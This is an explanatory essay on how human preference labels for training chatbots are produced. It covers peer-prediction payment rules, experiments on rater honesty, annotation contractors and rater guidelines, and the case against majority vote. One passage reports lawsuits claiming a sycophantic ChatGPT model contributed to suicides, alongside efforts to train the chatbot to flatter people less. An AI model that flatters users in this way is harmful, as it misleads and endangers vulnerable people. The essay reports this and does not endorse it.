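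The truth serum still assumes that raters share the same background beliefs. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that Prelec's version guarantees an honest equilibrium only with an infinite number of raters, though later versions work with three. Making a prediction for every comparison would also slow raters down. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) doubt that such rules will be widely used, partly because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

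Raters could also all agree to report the opposite of their views and adjust their predictions to match. They would score the same as if they had answered honestly, because the formula doesn't depend on what the answers mean. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that a large class of rules can't pay strictly more for honesty than for certain schemes of this kind. Shnayder and colleagues aren't worried about this, because swapping the answers takes coordination and earns raters nothing extra.

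### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to stop paying raters who always give the same answer. Their rule compares two raters across several tasks:

$$S = \mathbb{1}[a_s = b_s] - \mathbb{1}[a_t = b_u]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The raters earn a point if their answers $a_s$ and $b_s$ match on a comparison $s$ that both judged. They lose a point if the first rater's answer to another comparison, $t$, matches the second rater's answer to a third, $u$. Matches between unrelated comparisons show how often the raters would agree by chance.

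In the example, two honest raters agree on 62.5% of shared comparisons and 54.5% of unrelated ones, so they average 0.08 points. Raters who always pick the cautious answer agree every time in both cases and get nothing. At 10 cents a point, the average pay is:

| Strategy | Output agreement | Multi-task rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6.3 cents | 0.8 cents |
| One rater always picks cautious, the others are honest | 6.5 cents for that rater | 0 cents for that rater |
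| Everyone always picks cautious | 10 cents | 0 cents |

Suppose a rater prefers the blunt answer. A peer has a 46% chance of picking that answer in this comparison, compared with 35% in an unrelated one, so answering honestly raises the rater's expected score. A peer is more likely to pick the cautious answer, but the chance is 54% here and 65% in an unrelated comparison, so picking it would lower the rater's expected score.

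Always giving the same answer is still an equilibrium, because a rater whose peers all do this gets zero whatever they answer, but it now pays less than honesty. The requester doesn't need to know the percentages, and the rule works with as few as two raters and three tasks. Raters must not know which comparisons count for the bonus, and must have no way to tell comparisons apart in advance except by their own judgment.

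The rule can fail when there are more than two possible answers. If a peer often says "slightly better" when a rater thinks "much better", the two can earn more by reporting both grades as "slightly better". Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 peer assessments by students in online courses. The condition that rules out such merging held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none of those with more.

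Their solution, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, counts two answers as a match whenever they occur together more often than chance predicts:

$$\Delta_{ij} = P(i, j) - P(i)P(j) > 0$$

"Slightly better" and "much better" might then count as a match, so raters would gain nothing by merging them. The requester only needs to know which pairs of answers have a positive $\Delta$, and can estimate this from the raters' answers given enough tasks. No strategy pays more than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the rater's own judgment pays less. But some dishonest strategies can pay the same, because the rule may not distinguish between closely related answers.

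### What people do under these rules

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on whether people settle on the honest equilibrium. They told Mechanical Turk workers a story about children collecting sweets at Halloween. Each group visits one of two houses, chosen with equal probability. Both houses give out M&M's and gummy bears, but M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at one house and 70% at the other. Each player secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which type it was, and the clown pays according to everyone's claims.

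Players in groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. In a comparison condition, people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Each player's bonus equalled their average pay per round. In all, 1,988 people took part.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay for matching on M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's, at most 5% with everyone honest |
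| Equal pay for matching on either sweet | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% ended with everyone claiming gummy bears, under 4% with everyone honest |
| Identical claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game ended with everyone honest |
| Identical claims pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game ended with everyone honest |
| Flat pay | $0.90 | (Played alone) | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

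Payment rules that made identical claims unattractive kept most groups from settling on them but didn't make players honest. Under the rule where identical claims weren't an equilibrium, more than half the players made nearly random claims. Some may have found the payment table too complicated. The researchers conclude that peer prediction can do harm when honesty takes no more effort than strategic play.

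The experiment made dishonesty easy, because the instructions told players that they could claim either sweet, and players could study the payment table and learn from the others' claims. But the flat-pay group was also told it could claim either sweet, and it was mostly honest. A more important difference from rating work is that players could identify a sweet at a glance, while comparing two long medical answers takes effort. A rater on flat pay might skip the reading, so peer prediction could be more useful for that kind of work.

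The counting experiment by Faltings and colleagues, in which a matching bonus did no harm, had many possible answers. Shnayder and colleagues suggest that this made it harder for workers to coordinate without counting. Preference labels usually offer only a few options, so they are closer to the Halloween game in this respect.

Tests of the truth serum have been more encouraging. Gao, Mao and colleagues describe a 2012 study by John, Loewenstein and Prelec, who asked psychologists in an anonymous survey whether they had engaged in questionable research practices. More admitted to them when the truth serum determined the reward. This probably means more of them answered honestly, since few people would confess to something they hadn't done.

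Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared many incentive schemes for online workers, including a payment they explained with a description of the truth serum. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown count this among the studies in which people reported truthfully. But a description can work by persuading workers that honesty pays, whether or not they understand or respond to the formula. A company could tell workers this about any payment rule, although it would be deceptive if honesty didn't earn them more.

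Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 rules in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and concluded that the evidence for their effect on honesty is limited and generally weak. He suggests that simple, intuitive rules may be easier to test and use.

### Agreement on a shared cue

The multi-task rule stops raters from earning money by always giving the same answer, but they can still earn it by following a shared cue that varies between comparisons. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown use the example of students who grade each other's essays. Students can grade an essay by its length, formatting or number of grammatical mistakes instead of reading it. If they all use the same cue, they will agree far more often than chance predicts.

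A company's guidelines or familiar house style can be such a cue. Suppose the house style favours the first response in half of all comparisons and the second in the other half. Raters who all follow it agree on every shared comparison and on half of the unrelated ones, so at 10 cents a point the multi-task rule pays them 5 cents. If they gave their own views instead, and agreed on 70% of shared comparisons and half of the unrelated ones, they would earn only 2 cents.

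Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that if a payment rule uses only raters' reports and doesn't require advance knowledge of how views are distributed, there are situations where all raters do better by using a low-effort cue than by judging carefully and reporting honestly. The result covers the multi-task rules and later versions of the truth serum. If the cue produces the same pattern of answers as careful judgment, the rule has to pay the same for both, but using the cue takes less effort.

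The theorem doesn't show that raters will always follow the cue, because they have to recognise it and expect others to use it. That may be difficult if they work alone and the cue is obscure. But a company gives its guidelines to every rater and expects everyone to follow them. The researchers also assumed that the requester has no interest in the cue, while a company that wants its guidelines applied would be glad if raters coordinated on them. The objection matters if the company, or anyone who later uses the data, wants to know what raters themselves value.

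### Honest about what?

In the theory behind these payment rules, honesty means reporting what the rater perceived, called a "signal". A rater may perceive both that the blunt answer is more useful and that the cautious one fits the guidelines. If the rater thinks the task is to apply the guidelines, picking the cautious answer is honest. A payment rule can give this rater a reason to read the guidelines carefully and not answer at random, but it doesn't determine which of the two judgments the label records.

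Miller and colleagues recognised a version of this problem. They discuss the economist Canice Prendergast's "Yes-Man", an employee who has both an opinion about a business decision and some idea of what the boss will think of it. If the employee's pay depends on the boss's report, no scoring formula can separate the employee's opinion from the guess about the boss. Miller and colleagues recommend asking about each consideration separately. For instance, economists and computer scientists on the same review panel could judge a proposal from the perspective of each discipline.

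Rewarding honesty also can't produce a preference that a rater doesn't have. Ghafouri and colleagues found that, for 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful. Better pay might have made some of these annotators think harder, but others may have had no settled view to report.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's own solution is to stop comparing raters with each other. A trusted evaluator judges a random sample of the items, and the requester pays raters for agreeing on those and a flat amount for the rest. If careful work costs a rater $c$ in effort and raises their expected pay on a checked item by $G$, the share of items to check is at least

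$$p = \frac{c}{G}$$

For example, suppose a rater earns $1 for matching the evaluator on a checked item, and careful raters match 80% of the time while careless ones match 50%. Careful work raises the expected pay on a checked item by 30 cents. If the extra effort is worth 3 cents to the rater, the company needs to check 10% of items to make honest, careful work the best choice whatever other raters do. The researchers also prove that paying for the unchecked items by any of the existing peer-prediction rules they considered would not reduce the number of checks needed.

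Spot checks work well for grading essays, but no evaluator can check which headache answer a rater privately prefers. If the company's staff do the checking, raters earn more by predicting the company's view, as with gold questions. Spot checks therefore keep raters from coordinating on an easy cue, but put more pressure on them to apply the institutional norm.

### Recent work on RLHF and AI judges

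The multi-task rules make honesty pay best on average, but a company may pay a bonus only to raters whose score passes a cutoff. A strategy with a lower average score can give a better chance of passing if its scores vary more. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for rules under which honesty gives raters the best chance of passing any cutoff. This requires a fairly simple score, so the researchers focus on rules based on agreement.

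Most of these rules also assume that raters care about their answers only because of the pay. The ultimatum game experiments by Treiman and colleagues suggest otherwise, since participants gave up money to teach an AI to be fair. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers raters who misreport to influence the model. A rater who thinks chatbots are too timid might call a blunt answer "much better" when it is only slightly better, to offset other raters' caution. According to the paper, other researchers have designed payments to discourage this, often by adapting VCG, an auction method that charges people for the effect their reports have on everyone else.

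*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models, scoring their answers and then training models on the results with methods such as direct preference optimization. The paper calls the assumption of shared background beliefs unrealistic and proves that a large and diverse enough pool of models can make up for a lack of shared beliefs. Such diversity may be hard to achieve, because models trained on similar text can share habits such as a preference for long answers. Models that agree for this reason would have the same problem as raters who all follow a house style.

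## How clients and contractors set the meaning of labels

Many raters never deal with the company whose model they help to train. That company, the client, orders labels from a contractor, which hires the raters, briefs them and checks their work. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, its own researchers answered raters' questions. When a contractor manages the raters, its staff answer many of the questions, and each person who answers adds an interpretation of what the client wants.

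Suppose the company in the headache example uses a contractor:

| Person | What they decide | In the headache example |
|---|---|---|
| Client's staff | The guidelines and the labels on offer | Medical answers should be cautious |
| Project manager | How to explain the guidelines | "Medical" includes minor symptoms |
| Team leader | What to do in doubtful cases | The blunt answer isn't cautious enough |
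| Rater | Which answer fits | Picks the cautious answer |
| Reviewer | Whether the label stands | Would correct a label that favoured the blunt answer |

The blunt answer also tells the person to see a doctor if the headache gets worse, so the client's rule doesn't settle this comparison and the team leader has to decide. Someone who later reads the client's guidelines to find out what the labels mean won't find that decision there.

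### Annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, spent several weeks studying chains like this at two companies that label images for clients. The Buenos Aires company employed about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. The Sofia company had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East. The researchers also interviewed managers at larger companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and staff at a computer vision company in Berlin. They conducted 24 interviews in all and used code names for the people they quote.

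One of the Sofia company's clients wanted to train facial recognition software for phones. It emailed a few lines of instructions telling workers to draw a box around each face and label the person's sex, age group and ethnicity, choosing from Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". The list had no separate entry for people from the Middle East, where nearly all the company's workers came from, but Ali, who managed the project, said nobody had asked him about it. He zoomed in on a face and told the researchers "Everything is clear!" when they wondered how anyone could tell from a photo whether a person was over 65.

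For another client, the Sofia workers outlined the damage in photographs of cars and graded its severity. People can disagree about where a dent ends. When workers' labels were visibly inconsistent, Ali called them into the office to go over the task together. Eva, the company's founder, described the aim as "the standardization of everyone's understanding".

In Buenos Aires, one potential client let the workers make up the categories. It gave several companies the same job, counting and classifying vehicles in video of a petrol station, and planned to sign a contract with the best team. The workers started with five categories, including cars and vans, then had to decide whether an SUV is a car and whether ambulances need a separate category. They weren't used to such freedom, and some worried about not knowing what the client expected. "We try to guess what the client would value the most,"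 said Nati, who worked in quality assurance. The experiments on demand effects looked for this kind of guessing, but here it could affect which company won the contract.

### Why workers deferred to the client

Workers in Buenos Aires who were unsure about a label asked a reviewer. If the reviewer didn't know, the question went to the team leader, then to quality assurance, and finally to the client. At both companies, Miceli and colleagues found that workers resolved doubts more often by asking their superiors than by discussing them with each other. Elisabeth, a reviewer, remembered being sure of her interpretation on one project until the client rejected it and she concluded that she "had been wrong all along".

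Workers and managers had practical reasons to defer to clients. The client was paying, knew what product the labels were for, and had sometimes collected the images itself. Ali didn't know why the other client wanted pictures of damaged cars and hadn't asked, so he had little basis for questioning its categories. Deadlines were often short, and clear instructions with few categories made the work easier. Eva said that when in doubt "we usually obey everything that they say", because the client's interpretation was usually the one that made sense.

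Miceli and colleagues explain this deference with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a classification that people then accept as natural. In their view, workers had come to take for granted both the categories and the client's right to choose them.

But the workers may often have agreed with the client. The researchers report that the labels matched workers' own perceptions in most cases, and a worker can label a lorry correctly without suppressing an opinion. However, many of the workers in Sofia spoke limited English, the language of the interviews, and the researchers noticed that some oversimplified their answers. When these workers called a task easy, they may have had doubts they couldn't express in English.

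Clients also need labels that mean the same thing whoever makes them. Eva believed the car photographs were for an app that would process insurance claims. Such an app would work badly if each worker applied their own idea of "severe" damage. A client that wants to check chatbot answers against its policy needs the same consistency. But if the client wants to know which answers people like, standardising everyone's understanding removes the information it wants.

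### Warnings, menus and bans

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) extended this research to three online platforms that employ people in Venezuela. It analysed 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews, including some from the earlier study, so the two studies are not fully independent. It also continued the research at the Buenos Aires company, where managers had drafted some instructions with the largest client. Platform workers usually had only a document to go by.

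Many of these documents assumed an American point of view. "Foreign language", for example, meant any language except English. Gonzalo, who labelled hateful posts, said that requesters would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently. They would mark his work as wrong if he disagreed. This is better evidence than general remarks about obedience because Gonzalo described a type of post where the expected label contradicted his own judgment.

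One document included the statement "We value your individual opinion", followed by a warning to raters that the requester would ban and refuse to pay anyone who gave "low quality responses". A rater who reads both has to wonder which opinions the requester would consider low quality.

The software also restricted answers. Workers usually chose from a menu, and none of the three platforms let them change the labels or suggest new ones, though one had room for comments on AI outputs. If a form only asks which answer is better and has no comment box, a rater who thinks both headache answers are bad can't say so.

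The platforms also scored workers automatically. According to Miceli and Posada, who relied on workers' accounts and earlier research on Mechanical Turk, the software showed workers the same item again to see if their answer changed, compared their answers with ones it already had, and treated the most common answer as correct. Many groups of workers wrote guides to help members match the majority and keep their scores high. The theory of output agreement predicts this behavior, although these workers were trying to keep their accounts rather than win a bonus.

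Losing an account could be disastrous. The Venezuelan workers earned about $20 a week on average and said the minimum wage at the time was about $1 a month. Olivia, who has diabetes and had to pay for her own insulin, said the platform was her only source of income. Workers couldn't withdraw their earnings until the total reached a minimum of $5 to $12, and those banned before then lost the money. Juan lost his account despite a high accuracy score and never found out why.

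Miceli and Posada conclude that poverty and dependence make workers obedient to instructions. This is plausible, but they didn't compare these workers with people who could afford to lose the job. They also recruited the Venezuelan workers through online groups and personal referrals, so workers who share guides and warnings were probably overrepresented.

### Guides for today's chatbot raters

Those workers mostly labelled images and short texts, and the fieldwork ended in 2021. For the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described how contractors now rate ChatGPT's answers. Cox saw their instruction guides, chat channels and rating system. Hundreds of contractors work on the project, and they complete each task in three stages:

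1. They read a prompt from a real ChatGPT user, sometimes with the whole conversation.
2. They summarise what they believe the user is asking for.
3. They rate and critique several responses.

According to one guide, an excellent response shows an understanding of what the user intends, helps accurately, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Internal documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter people less, agree with them less readily, and not present itself as human.

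This procedure leaves little room for raters' own tastes. In the second stage, raters guess what somebody else wants, sometimes using a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about that person, which can include where they live. In the third stage, they apply OpenAI's standard, so a rater who enjoys flattery should still give a flattering response a low score. "Appropriately warm" is vague, though, and raters may well interpret it by their own sense of how warm a chatbot should be.

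OpenAI has a serious reason to overrule raters on flattery. Several lawsuits claim that its sycophantic 4o model contributed to people's suicides. If raters like being flattered, labels that sincerely record their preferences could make sycophancy worse.

OpenAI's reply to 404 Media was about users' privacy. The company said it filters personal information out of conversations before contractors see them, and acknowledged that some sensitive details still get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human reviewers to improve its models.

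Raters who work on other companies' chatbots describe similar jobs. One who finds work through the platform Outlier told the journalism site Nieman Lab about rating real conversations with Meta AI and ChatGPT against a rubric. The rater checked, for example, that a cover letter included the experience the job description asked for, made grammatical sense and had the right tone. In 2025, a writer for the New Zealand magazine The Spinoff described reading long documents on how to rate accuracy, instruction following, writing style and safety, then taking an online assessment.

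That writer earned US$350 for seven or eight hours of onboarding. Raters evidently don't have to be poor to start from someone else's criteria, though a person with other income can more easily quit a job whose criteria they dislike.

Some raters don't know what the job is when they accept it. Bansal (2025), in the Guardian's *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*, describes Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas whom a recruiter approached about a job as a "writing analyst". Sawyer expected to write, but the job was to rate and moderate AI output, including meeting notes and chats summarised by Google's Gemini. People hired this way can't choose a client whose standards they share, so their agreement with the guidelines is less likely to come from self-selection.

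### Time limits and missing training

Even a rater who wants to follow the guidelines needs time to read them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes data work in the United States, based on a survey of 160 workers and 15 interviews. The report comes from the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which belongs to the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity.

In the survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Many contractors' tasks come with an estimated completion time, and more than half of the workers given estimates felt they were often too short for accurate work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also list unclear evaluation metrics among the ways workers lack control over their work. A rater who doesn't know how the contractor will score a label has to guess, just like one whose guidelines don't cover the case.

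The union wrote the report to argue for better conditions, and 160 people are a small part of this workforce. The InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey found their instructions clear, but they belonged to a small team that could ask the researchers questions.

If the union's figures are roughly typical, some labels match neither the rater's considered view nor the client's standard. A rater with a minute left may skim both answers about headaches and pick the one that looks more thorough.

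### Labels that an AI helped to make

Some raters use AI to save time. In the week after the first article, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that multiple contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for this. One contractor said it happens "all the time" and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. This is one person's impression, so it doesn't give a reliable rate. According to an internal document, the projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors.

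Other contractors check for raters who use AI. Their instructions forbid AI detection software as unreliable, and the checkers can't use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They look for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. They must not tell a rater what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

Two of the contractors who spoke to Cox worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to review material for ChatGPT. Mercor said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. One contractor admitted using AI, saying they had needed "a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job. They shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

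If a rater asks a chatbot which answer about a headache is better and copies its choice, the label records the chatbot's judgment rather than the rater's own values or reading of the guidelines. Earlier raters' labels may have shaped that judgment. A cautious chatbot would produce a cautious label, which the client could easily mistake for careful work by a rater who understood the guidelines. But a rater who chooses an answer alone and then uses AI to polish the written critique has still made the choice. Contractors ban both uses of AI, so the number of raters dismissed for breaking the ban would not show how many preference labels came from an AI.

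Cox also spoke to someone who had trained models for various AI companies and sometimes chose the worst response on purpose, to sabotage the training. At other times they paid no attention and chose at random. They doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. Deliberately bad labels express a value of some kind, opposition to the work, but anyone who reads them as preferences between answers will get the rater's opinion backwards.

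### How many labels the chain changes

Most resistance in the earlier studies was less dramatic. Venezuelan workers warned each other about faulty tasks and unreliable requesters. Some also wrote guides in Spanish, because most of those interviewed knew little English and one platform's automatic translations contained errors. These guides translated the categories, definitions and examples and explained when to apply them, so a rater might learn what "hateful" meant from a colleague and never read the client's definition closely. But the workers who wrote them were mainly trying to help others comply. In a guide to labelling hate speech, one worker promised the most important tips for avoiding a ban.

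The people interviewed in these studies describe pressure to follow the client, and sometimes a case where they disagreed. But neither interviews nor leaked guides can show what share of labels would have been different without the client's instructions. That share probably varies a lot between marking dents and judging hate speech.

Contractors could partly answer this from their own records. The Buenos Aires company tracked changes to clients' instructions, partly to protect itself in disputes. A contractor that also saves each label before and after review can count the corrections, but the count would miss cases where raters had adjusted their choices before review. Suppose raters label 1,000 comparisons like the headache question, reviewers change 30 of the labels, and the team leader's ruling had already persuaded raters to choose the cautious answer in another 200 cases. Those 200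 labels would look the same as labels nobody had influenced.

Miceli and colleagues want clients and contractors to publish more about how they make their datasets, including whose reasoning lies behind the categories and who resolved disagreements. They expect some companies to object that this would reveal trade secrets. The client with the damaged cars had already asked the researchers not to publish its labels, which it considered a strategic advantage.

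## Majority vote and the perspectivist objection

When several raters judge the same item, the requester often wants a single label. The usual method is majority vote, which makes the most common answer the label and leaves the other answers out of the training data. A label chosen by three of five raters then counts as much as one chosen by all five.

Perspectivists, researchers who treat disagreement between raters as information, object that majority vote discards the views of everyone in the minority. Their objection is strongest when raters gave their own opinions. When raters applied guidelines instead, as many do, it is less clear what the discarded labels represent.

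### When a majority is likely to be right

The classic argument for majority vote is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and one of them is right. Each person has the same chance $p$ of finding it, and people make their mistakes independently. For an odd number of people $n$, the chance that the majority is right is

$$P(n) = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

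If $p$ is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as $n$ grows. When each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among five raters is right 84% of the time, and one among fifteen is right 95% of the time.

The theorem can fail in several ways. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of fifteen just 21%. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) points out that this can happen in medicine, where a case may be so complex that most raters get it wrong and the real experts are a minority. Raters can also share a mistake. If the same ambiguous sentence in the guidelines misleads all five, their votes together provide little more evidence than a single vote.

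There also has to be a right answer. Whether a chatbot's reply names a drug is a question of fact, but when raters are asked which answer about a headache they would rather receive, a vote can only show which preference is more common.

### What happens to a view held by a fifth of raters

Suppose 20% of a large pool of raters belong to a group that finds a certain kind of post harmful, and the other 80% find it harmless. Everyone labels honestly and nobody makes a slip. The requester draws five raters at random for each post, so a post gets the label "harmful" only if at least three of them come from the group. The chance of that is

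$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

| Raters per post | Posts that get the label "harmful" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 9 | 2.0% |
| 15 | 0.4% |

Adding raters makes a majority-vote label more accurate under Condorcet's conditions, but when a minority group holds a different view, it makes that view appear in fewer labels. Using one rater per item, as OpenAI did for most InstructGPT comparisons, would at least keep the view in proportion to the group's share of raters.

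The same arithmetic applies to preference labels. If 20% of raters prefer the blunt headache answer, a reward model trained on single labels will put the cautious answer ahead by $\ln(80/20)$, or 1.4 points. A model trained on majority labels from groups of five raters will double that lead to 2.8 points.

Out of 1,000 such posts, about 58 will be labeled "harmful" and 942 won't, although they are all alike. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes this problem, in which two sentences with the same offensive phrase can get opposite labels because different people happened to rate them, adding noise to the training data. Each rater may have been consistent. A developer who looked at the 58 posts would probably take their labels for errors.

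### The perspectivist case

Aroyo and Welty (2015) gave an influential early version of the argument in *Truth Is a Lie*. They asked online workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. Everyone agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. Workers split over a sentence about the Second World War, when antibiotics were scarce and people used DDT on the insects that spread typhus. A reader can infer from that sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, but it doesn't state it outright. The split was a sign that the sentence was a poor example to train software on, and a majority label would have hidden the disagreement.

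Aroyo and Welty also criticise the habit of adding instructions whenever raters disagree. In their experience, more precise guidelines remove disagreement only by making raters choose answers "they may not actually think are valid". Under one set of guidelines, raters had to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky had come somewhere to escape the chaos of the nation's capital counted as locating her in the capital. Aroyo and Welty prefer short instructions and many raters, and found that the spread of answers became stable at about 15 workers per sentence.

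Cabitza and colleagues turned such criticisms into a general programme. They distinguish weak perspectivism, in which developers collect many opinions but still reduce them to one label, from strong perspectivism, in which developers keep all the labels when they train or test a model. In one of their examples, 13 radiologists each diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority more than 89% of the time. Cabitza and colleagues say the majority label represented the radiologists poorly. But a diagnosis has a right answer, so it matters more whether the majority was correct than whether it resembled any one doctor. The argument works better for their other example, on recognising emotions, where the average rater agreed with the majority much less often.

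In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how well majority labels matched each rater's own labels in three public datasets. For disgust in online comments, 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. In a sentiment dataset, agreement was similarly low for over 450 of 1,481 raters. White raters in that dataset had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority, and Black raters had an average of 0.37. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the typical difference between raters of the same race. Differences by gender and politics weren't significant.

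Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that low agreement with the majority can also come from careless work. To show that majority vote loses real opinions, perspectivists need evidence that raters disagree in consistent ways.

### Evidence that disagreement is systematic

Some disagreement is noise. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a study of four language tasks in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

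But raters' attitudes can predict their labels quite well. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, such as one about not liking Black doctors. The researchers did not define offensive or racist language because they wanted people's own perceptions. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the five posts as less racist ($r = -0.57$), while those who thought hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist ($r = 0.53$).

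Race predicted the ratings much less strongly. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black participants gave these posts an average of 3.85 and white participants 3.59. A second study, with 571 posts and 173 people, found associations with attitudes that were weaker but in the same direction. Participants in the main study answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit their ratings, but correlations this large are hard to explain as random mistakes. The majority label on such a post depends partly on the attitudes of whoever happened to rate it.

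In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two public datasets of comparisons between chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater considered the first response significantly better and at least one considered the second significantly better. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the items with the most disagreement.

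The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and worked out likely causes. A pair could have several:

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request from the user | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
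| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes, but they inferred this from the responses without asking the raters. HelpSteer2's raters had to score each response for overall helpfulness. A rater who marks down a long answer may dislike long answers, or may think that padding is unhelpful by the standard of the task.

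In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied whether raters have recognisable habits. Four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer. Software correctly identified the rater from a single label and explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right 96% of the time after averaging 50 of a rater's answers and removing much of the effect of the sentences' content. The raters also used the labels differently, and one chose "neutral" more often than the rest.

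These habits are stable, but they may not reflect raters' values. Some concern writing style, such as whether one sentence follows from another, which has little to do with anyone's values. A rater can also apply a guideline in a stable, personal way, just as a strict teacher and a lenient one may use the same marking scheme for years and still give consistently different marks.

### Keeping distributions, raters or juries

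The simplest alternative to majority vote is to train on the distribution of labels. If four of five raters call a post harmless, the training target becomes 80% harmless and 20% harmful. Developers adjust the model to minimise

$$L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

where $q_k$ is the share of raters who chose label $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives it. The loss is smallest when the two match. With a majority label, $q$ is 1 for "harmless" and 0 for "harmful", so training pushes the model towards certainty.

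A split of 80 to 20 could still mean that a fifth of raters firmly object or that everyone wavers. Zhang and colleagues tried to capture more of this difference with a reward model that predicts an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each response, and treats each rater's score as a draw from the corresponding bell curve. If a rater's scores for two responses differ by less than 0.5, the model predicts a tie. A gap of 0.5 to 1.5 means a slight preference, and anything larger means a significant one.

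Suppose both headache answers have the same average score. If the difference between a rater's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will rate the answers as tied and almost none will strongly prefer either one. If the standard deviation is 1.5, it predicts that only 26% will rate them as tied, while 16% will strongly prefer the blunt answer and another 16% the cautious one. An ordinary reward model gives the two answers equal scores in both cases.

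In practice, ordinary reward models often do worse than that. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the average helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. The gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 1.34 when they were deeply divided. The models that predicted a range of scores were about as good at picking the response raters preferred and better at spotting divided pairs, though far from reliable. Given one divided and one undivided pair from MultiPref, the range-predicting model would identify the divided one about 62% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the ordinary models did slightly worse.

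Developers can also model each rater separately. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did this with 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen people had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three people labelling each post. The 18 rater models shared the part that processes the text, but each had its own final layer, trained only on that rater's labels. To get a single label for a new post, the researchers predicted all 18 raters' answers and took the majority.

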